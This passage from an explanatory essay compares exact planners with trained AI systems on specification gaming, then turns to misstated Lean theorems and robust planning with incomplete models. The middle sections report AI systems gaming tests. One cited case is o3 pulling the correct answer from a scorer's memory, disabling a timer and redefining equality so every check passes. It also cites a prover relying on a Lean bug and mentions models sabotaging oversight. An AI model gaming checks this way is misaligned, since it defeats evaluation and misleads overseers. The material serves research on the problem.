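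In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) conducted an early systematic study of when policies exploit flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic rules, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards and scored them by the intended ones. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

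In one traffic task, the policy controlled a few of the cars that had to merge onto a highway. The intended reward favored short commutes, but the flawed one measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

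The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain level of capability. It did not fall in the other four cases. In one of these, the flawed reward was for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible, and the intended reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Whether a flaw counts as harmless can depend on how it is tested. Pan and colleagues list another Riverraid reward as harmless, although training on it for longer eventually lowered the intended reward.

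Unlike a learned system, an exact planner doesn't go through a less capable stage in which it overlooks the exploit. Its behavior can also change suddenly, but this happens because the problem changes, as when a road closure makes the unintended plan optimal.

Trained systems can go wrong even when the reward is correct. In one experiment, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. This looked correct in training because running right also led to the coin. A planner whose goal is to hold the coin can't make this mistake, because a sequence of actions that ends without the coin is not a valid plan.

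A trained system can misbehave with a correct reward and behave well with a flawed one. A bug-free, exact planner can produce an unintended plan only if at least one optimal plan is unintended, and it is certain to do so if all of them are.

### How often language models game their tasks

Since 2025, most research on specification gaming has concerned language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. An influential early report was *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR had given OpenAI's o3 tasks in software development and AI research.

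In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program compared the result with a known correct answer and measured the running time. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the function that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the code appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that every comparison came out true.

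METR found specification gaming in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, which implies a rate of about 30 percent, and it occurred in every run of one task. The rate may have been higher on the second collection because the model could read the whole scoring function. METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

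A newer benchmark of long engineering tasks, *OWE-Bench* (2026), hides the scoring from the models. Reviewers found attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models, or 1.3 percent. The highest rate for any model was 5.3 percent. No attempt to tamper with the scoring raised a score, and only eight attempts of any kind earned points. The lower rate fits METR's explanation but does not prove that hiding the scoring helps, because the models and tasks differ from METR's.

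*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight test settings built to find out what causes gaming. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that each answer has the right format. Inventing a summary of that file counts as gaming. In another, a salesperson's valid sales fall short of a quota, and the model can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. Earlier work was narrower. A 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues, for example, showed gaming in a single artificial setting.

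Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. The tests included four pairs of models in which the second was a version of the first with further training in reasoning. The rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher after this training. Averaged over the pairs, it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models without the further training could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

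### Whether the system can recognize the departure

A planner has no information about what its author wanted beyond the text of the model, so it cannot knowingly go against anyone's intention. As METR points out, the boat policy was in much the same position because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented.

Language models have information about what people want. After o3 produced a plan to copy the correct answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so it does not always identify a conflict with the user's intention.

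This knowledge did not prevent the behavior. METR added instructions to one task, such as a request not to cheat, but they made almost no difference over 20 runs per instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the particular exploit, which lowered the rate of exploitation for all but one model and brought it close to zero in the sales setting. But someone has to know about the exploit beforehand to write such an instruction. A modeler who knows about an exploit can give a planner a constraint against it, and a sound planner will never return a plan that breaks the constraint as written.

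A model may also do what its developers want only because it expects a reward from the grader, the program that scores its answers. This motive is hidden as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing what a model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the model is following the grader.

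They applied this method to an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, neither with any safety training. In the test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
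| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further reinforcement learning made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The public version of o3 had safety training, so the rates don't describe it. A planner requires no such experiment, because anyone can read its goal and costs in the file.

A system that can describe how it departs from the intended task is also easier to monitor in one respect. METR wrote a classifier to detect plans to cheat in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that they contained such plans. A planner's search record contains nothing comparable, because a step that exploits a modeling error looks like any other step.

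### Editing a line and retraining a model

Once a modeler has traced a planner's unintended plan to a missing line, adding the line changes the next plan immediately. The planner keeps nothing from earlier runs. The repair may still take several rounds, because one error can hide another. Suppose the truck model lacks two delete effects, the one that removes the truck from its old location and the one that removes an unloaded package from the truck:

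| State of the model | Optimal plan for ten packages | Can a real truck carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects missing | 21 actions | No |
| Old location corrected | 30 actions | No |
| Both corrected | 39 actions | Yes |

After the first correction, the planner returns a new impossible plan, in which the truck unloads packages at the depot to make room for more. This resembles a trained system that finds a second exploit after its developers fix the first. But the planner has not improved at finding exploits, and it can't return the 21-action plan again while the correction stays in the model.

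Developers can edit a reward or a scoring program as easily as a planner's model, but the edit does not change a policy they have already trained. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests. It had presumably learned to cheat in training, and the behavior carried over to scoring programs it had never encountered, whereas a planner exploits only the model it is given.

Learned systems can also carry habits from training into behavior that nobody rewarded. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On tasks outside that training, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, as evidence that exploitable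 rewards can lead to wider misbehavior, such as sabotaging code or oversight.

Penalizing the cheating that a monitor flags can make matters worse, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring program, which is closer to how a modeler repairs a planning model. The learned model still needs further training with the corrected program, and Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove a general tendency to please graders. A model that correctly predicts how the new grader will score its work earns full reward, so training does not penalize the tendency.

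### The case for treating both as one problem

On an opposing view, planners and learned systems differ in mechanism but share the same underlying problem, which is that a program optimizes a written objective that differs from the intended one. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations. Its explanation for misspecification applies to both planners and learners. People choose a reward that would work if the agent were as they imagine it, but they may have wrong beliefs about the agent or fail to work out what it will do.

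The mathematics can be the same too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a reward r into the quality q that people want and an irrelevant feature s that the reward also favors:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on real quality. Suppose α is 0.8. Answer A has a quality of 0.9 and 0.1 of the irrelevant feature, so its reward is 0.74. Answer B has a quality of only 0.7 but the maximum amount of the feature (1), so its reward is 0.76.

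An exact optimizer always chooses B. In a common form of training for language models, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. If the two answers start out equally likely, the model chooses B as follows:

| λ | Chance of the worse answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 88% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

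An exact planner is the limit of a series of increasingly strong optimizers. This comparison explains why stronger optimization can turn a slight flaw in the reward into a consistent preference for the worse answer. It also fits the traffic task, in which only the larger networks stopped their cars.

The shared view is right that the danger lies in options that the written objective rates too highly. A planner can therefore help a designer look for such options in a small, explicit version of a task before training anything. But the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum for a given λ, so it does not cover an exploit that training never encounters, or the program that ran past the coin under a correct reward. It also gives no reason to expect a habit to persist elsewhere after a designer corrects one reward. Planners and trained systems are much alike for the purpose of deciding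 what to write in a specification, but not for predicting what a particular system will do or how to repair it.

### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

AI systems that prove theorems combine a learned program with an exact check. Many write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Like a plan validator, the kernel does not check whether the formal statement correctly translates the original problem.

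Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on thirteen versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements, many of them duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate that the statement was impossible to prove or trivially true. One cause is that Lean, like PDDL, assigns definite values to cases that would otherwise be undefined or unspecified. In Lean's natural-number arithmetic, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0. Someone who forgets to exclude such cases when translating a problem into Lean changes the problem without getting an error message.

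Leaving out a precondition in planning makes more plans valid, but leaving out a hypothesis in theorem proving makes the theorem stronger, which can only rule out proofs and may make the theorem false. An unwanted extra hypothesis makes the theorem weaker and can allow more proofs, and if the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Leaving out part of a theorem's intended conclusion makes it easier to prove, just as leaving out part of a planning goal makes it easier to reach.

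Errors that make a statement impossible to prove lower test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and retested two AI provers that had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. Errors that simplify a problem raise scores because a prover gets full credit for the simplified version, as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out.

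As with planning models, people more easily notice errors that block a solution. *AI4SLT* (2026) calls a successful proof of a misstated goal the most dangerous failure its researchers encountered. In the three cases it describes, though, the statements were false and the AI system kept failing to prove them. The system had reviewed the statements several times without finding the mistake, and it proposed ever larger changes to the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. If a statement had been too weak instead, the system would have finished the proof, without the repeated failures that signaled a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lets provers submit a proof of the negation, which can expose a statement that an error has made false, but not one that is true and too easy.

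It can be unclear which theorem was intended. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a statement of problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as the exploitation of a faulty translation. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Thomas Bloom instead said that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle correctly proved the easier one. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that contained the Lean statement, adds that the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof never used it. If Bloom's guess is right, the error was in Erdős's own text, and a perfect translation would have preserved it. A similar doubt arose over problem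 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a first AI proof settled one version of the problem, and a later run of Aristotle was needed to resolve it fully.

A prover that proves an easier theorem than its users meant is like the planner if it has only the formal statement to work from. Learned provers can also exploit the checking process, as o3 did. An older version of Lean had a bug that let one command report success without a complete proof, and at least three supposed proofs by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Correcting the theorem statements would not have helped, because the fault was in Lean.

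Misstated theorems are easier to fix than habits learned in training, because it is enough to edit the statement and recheck the old proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected misstatements in a collection that now has 7,559 statements. It also reports that AI provers are run on the collection regularly, and that reading the results mainly reveals misstatements. Even so, a later audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove, seven differed in minor ways that made them no easier, and three were weaker than intended.

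Writing and reviewing the statement before anyone has a proof gives some protection, for the same reason that separate requirements helped to test the Remote Agent. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, its formal proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical adaptations. So the people who had translated the problem were not the ones who needed the proof to succeed.

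## Planning with a model known to be incomplete

In the models discussed so far, anything left out is taken not to apply. A modeler who suspects that crossing a bridge requires a permit has to either include that precondition or omit it. Other models let the modeler mark the precondition as uncertain, and a planner can then look for plans that work whether or not the permit is required.

### Possible preconditions and effects

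Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, add three lists to each action:

- possible preconditions, facts that the action may require;
- possible add effects, facts that it may make true;
- possible delete effects, facts that it may make false.

Each entry has a weight, which is the modeler's estimate of the probability that the entry is real. An entry with no stated weight gets 1/2. Deciding for every entry whether it is real produces an ordinary domain model, called a completion. With K entries there are 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

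R(π) = Σ Pr(D), over all completions D in which π reaches the goal

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the entries are independent. Pr(D) is then a product with one factor per entry, which is the entry's weight w if the entry is real in D and 1 − w if it isn't. If every weight is 1/2, robustness is the share of completions in which the plan works.

Uncertainty about what an incomplete model leaves out is different from randomness in an action's outcome. In one example, a robot's gripper may be unable to lift heavy balls. If so, every attempt to lift one will fail, so retrying doesn't help.

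Listing an effect as possible can be enough for a planner to find the right plan. In the truck model from the section on delete effects, the modeler forgot that driving removes the truck from its old location. Suppose the modeler had listed this as a possible delete effect with weight 1/2. The impossible 21-action plan for ten packages works in only one of the two completions, so its robustness is 1/2. The 39-action plan works in both, so its robustness is 1. A planner that looks for the most robust plan will therefore avoid the impossible one, even though the model doesn't specify which completion is correct.

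### A bridge and a ferry

Suppose a heavily loaded truck has to get from a depot to a customer across a river. It can cross a bridge in one action. It can also drive to a port, take a ferry and drive on to the customer, which takes three. The modeler suspects that the bridge requires a permit and a light load, and that the ferry requires a reservation. The truck has none of these. The three possible preconditions give eight completions:

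| Permit required | Light load required | Reservation required | Bridge plan | Ferry plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Works | Works |
| No | No | Yes | Works | Fails |
| No | Yes | No | Fails | Works |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | Works |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fails | Works |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |

With equal weights, the bridge plan has a robustness of 1/4 and the ferry plan 1/2. Different weights can reverse this ranking. If the modeler is 90 percent sure that the reservation is required but gives the permit and the light load only a 20 percent chance each of being required, the bridge plan's robustness rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the ferry plan's drops to 0.1.

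An ordinary planner could use the same model in two ways, which *Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) calls optimistic and pessimistic. An optimistic planner ignores all three suspicions and chooses the bridge because it is shorter, while a pessimistic planner treats them all as real and finds no plan. Robertson gives the example of a printer that may jam after an A4 sheet. A pessimistic planner would find no way to print two sheets in a row.

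### What happens when an action fails

A plan's robustness value also depends on how an unmet precondition affects the rest of the plan. Nguyen (2014) compares two rules in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*. Under the strict rule, one action with an unmet precondition makes the whole plan fail. Under the generous rule, that action changes nothing and the plan continues with the next action.

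The choice of rule matters for a plan with a backup. Suppose the truck tries the bridge and then carries out the three steps of the ferry plan. Under the generous rule, this plan works in five of the eight completions. If the bridge action succeeds, the truck is at the customer and the remaining steps have no effect. If it fails, the truck is still at the depot and can try the ferry. Under the strict rule, the plan works in none of the completions, because either the bridge action fails or the truck is no longer at the depot when it should leave for the port.

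Nguyen and colleagues prefer the generous rule because it lets a planner add backups. But the rule assumes that failure is harmless. This is reasonable if a guard turns the truck away for lack of a permit, but not if the bridge cannot carry the load, because the truck will then be unable to carry out a backup.

### Finding robust plans

Calculating the robustness of even a single plan is #P-complete, or about as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nguyen and colleagues therefore translate the search for a robust plan into conformant probabilistic planning, for which planners already exist. In this kind of problem, the initial state is uncertain, the plan runs without any observations, and it must reach the goal with at least a given probability.

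The translation adds a hidden fact for each entry, such as "the bridge requires a permit". No action changes these facts, and their probabilities in the initial state are the entries' weights. Each action gets a separate conditional effect for every combination of its entries, so crossing the bridge, which has two entries, gets four. If the hidden fact about the permit is true and the truck has no permit, crossing does nothing. A plan reaches the goal with probability at least ρ in the translated problem exactly when its robustness in the original is at least ρ. To find the most robust plan, one raises ρ until no plan remains.

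In one test, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks. Either all of a manufacturer's robots could lift the containers or none could, and the chance that none could was 0.7. With robots from k manufacturers, the chance that at least one could do the job was 1 − 0.7ᵏ. When five manufacturers were available, the planner returned a 48-action plan for a required robustness of 0.3 and a 66-action plan for 0.4. The longer plan took about nine minutes to find and used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

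The researchers had designed this domain to offer backups. In an earlier version of the paper (2011), they also added uncertainty at random to four competition domains. In those domains, the planner found fewer ways to make a plan more robust and had difficulty reaching a required level of robustness in the time allowed.

### DeFAULT against a planner that assumes the best

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFAULT, a planner that works directly on the incomplete model and follows the strict rule. As it extends a plan, it records the completions in which each fact or action would fail. For the bridge plan, it would record "permit required or light load required".

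Counting these completions exactly is slow, so some versions of DeFAULT count explanations of failure instead. The simplest version counts only single entries that would each ruin the plan on their own. The bridge plan has two such entries and the ferry plan has one. The search gives priority to states that seem few actions from the goal and uses the risk of failure mainly to choose among similar options, because putting robustness first had made it much less able to handle large problems. DeFAULT therefore doesn't guarantee the most robust plan.

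The baseline was the same program with a standard distance estimate that assumed the best case for every entry. Each run had 20 minutes. The table shows how many problems the baseline and the simplest version of DeFAULT solved:

| Domain | Examples of what the model leaves open | Baseline | DeFAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Which paper sizes a module accepts | 403 | 262 |
| Bridges | Whether a troll under a bridge takes the treasure | 374 | 244 |
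| Barter World | Whether a trade succeeds | 465 | 394 |
| Pathways | What a chemical reaction in a cell needs and produces | 509 | 175 |
| Total | | 1,751 | 1,075 |

DeFAULT's plan worked in more completions than the baseline's plan 629 times, and in fewer 155 times. The baseline alone solved at least 676 problems, so the 155 cannot include all of those. The result is good evidence that reasoning about listed doubts improves the plans, but it also shows that the reasoning often prevents the planner from finding a plan. In Pathways, where DeFAULT solved the smallest share of problems, Robertson found that the methods produced plans of similar quality, so the extra work gained little.

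*A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) describes a later planner, PISA, which reduces the work by calculating upper and lower limits on robustness during the search. Nguyen reports that in five domains, PISA's plan was strictly more robust than DeFAULT's in 46 to 61 percent of the problems. DeFAULT did slightly better only in the Rover domain.

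### Treating a written reward as evidence

The same move is possible for goals. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. The evidence comes from the settings the designer had in mind. If v is the written reward, E the setting it was meant for and w a candidate for the intended reward, Bayes' rule gives

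P(w | v, E) ∝ P(v | w, E) · P(w)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a designer who wants w would write v. It is high if a robot that maximizes v in setting E would also score well on w. The formula does not require v to be right in other settings.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for maps with grass, dirt paths and a target, and the robot then has to cross maps that also contain lava. Because the original maps had no lava, the written reward would have worked equally well on them whatever value the designer placed on lava, so it gives no evidence of that value. The robot considers many rewards that are consistent with the designer's choice and picks the route whose lowest score under any of them is highest. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

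Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps. If the candidate rewards for lava range from −10 to 10, the direct route could score as low as −14, so the robot takes the detour, which scores −8. It would also avoid a square of gold if the candidate rewards for gold covered the same range.

A planner could apply this reasoning to the courier whose price the modeler forgot. If the modeler was thinking only of jobs for the company's own driver, the missing price is little evidence that couriers are free.

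### Doubts that nobody listed

All of the robustness calculations assume, as Nguyen and colleagues state, that the correct model is one of the completions. If a fact appears on none of an action's lists, the calculations treat the action as neither requiring nor changing it. For example, if a modeler forgets that a robot arm can pick up only clear blocks, and doesn't list "clear" even as a possible precondition, the plan that takes a block from under a tower has a robustness of 1, the highest possible value. The method helps with omissions that a modeler suspects, but most of the errors described earlier were omissions that nobody suspected.

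A different default would catch this error. In 2002, Garland and Lesh, who were among the first to study incomplete action descriptions, had modelers list what an action does *not* depend on and treated everything else as a possible precondition. Robertson points out that the two notations can express the same models and compares them by length, but they also differ in what happens when a modeler forgets something. In Garland and Lesh's notation, if the modeler forgets "clear", it remains a possible precondition, so the tower plan looks risky.

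This default creates a great many doubts. If an action has 20 unmet possible preconditions with weight 1/2, its chance of success is about one in a million. Even with a weight of 1 percent each, the chance is only 82 percent, and a plan with five such actions, each with its own doubts, has a 37 percent chance. The estimates fall for good plans as well as bad ones. The default also cannot help if the model has no fact for the thing that matters, such as the condition of a rug.

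The weights are another weak point, because omissions may not be independent. If a single regulation would impose both the permit and the light load, either both requirements are real or neither is. The bridge plan then has a robustness of 1/2 instead of 1/4, the same as the ferry plan. Nguyen and colleagues considered letting modelers describe such connections, but decided that this would be too demanding for them.

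### Learning, asking and caution

A machine can learn what its model lacks by observing the results of its actions. Weber and Bryce built an agent called Goalie that updates its knowledge after each action. If the state changes, the action worked, so any possible preconditions that were unmet are not real. If nothing changes, either at least one of them is real or the action had no visible effect. Goalie makes a new plan when it concludes that its current plan has failed or that the next action must fail.

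On longer tasks, Goalie took fewer actions and replanned less often with DeFAULT's plans than with best-case plans, but the total time was often longer because DeFAULT is slow. On tasks that took more than ten seconds, best-case planning was up to ten times faster.

Goalie learns only about listed entries. An outcome that no completion predicts would prove that the lists are incomplete, but it would not show what is missing. The example-based repair described earlier could then search for a correction, and feedback after deployment can reveal side effects. These methods help only if the machine survives its mistakes, so they would not help a diver stranded in a cave.

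Asking a person avoids the failed attempt, and the planner can use the model to choose a question worth asking. For the truck with equal weights, the best plan has a robustness of 1/2. If the planner may ask one question and asks about the reservation, there is a 1/2 chance that none is needed, in which case the ferry is certain to work. Otherwise it can try the bridge, which works in a quarter of cases. The overall chance of success rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. Asking about the permit instead would not raise the chance, because whatever the answer, the bridge plan is no better than the ferry plan. Weber and Bryce left asking such questions to future work.

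A planner can't ask about parts of its model that aren't marked as uncertain, but it can show a person its plans. For users who cannot state their preferences, Nguyen has the planner return a set of plans that differ as much as possible and lets the user choose. Someone who sees the one-action tower plan next to the five-action plan may well notice what is wrong with the shorter one. Comparing plans takes the user's time, and the user can still miss subtler errors.

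Of these approaches, only caution in unfamiliar states works without a list of possible model errors, an observed failure, or a person to consult. If every earlier plan picked up only clear blocks, a planner could treat picking up a covered block as suspect without knowing why the difference matters. The model still needs a fact that distinguishes clear blocks from covered ones, and someone has to decide how much unfamiliarity to allow. A strict limit would also reject good new plans, and finding plans that nobody has tried is one reason to use a planner.
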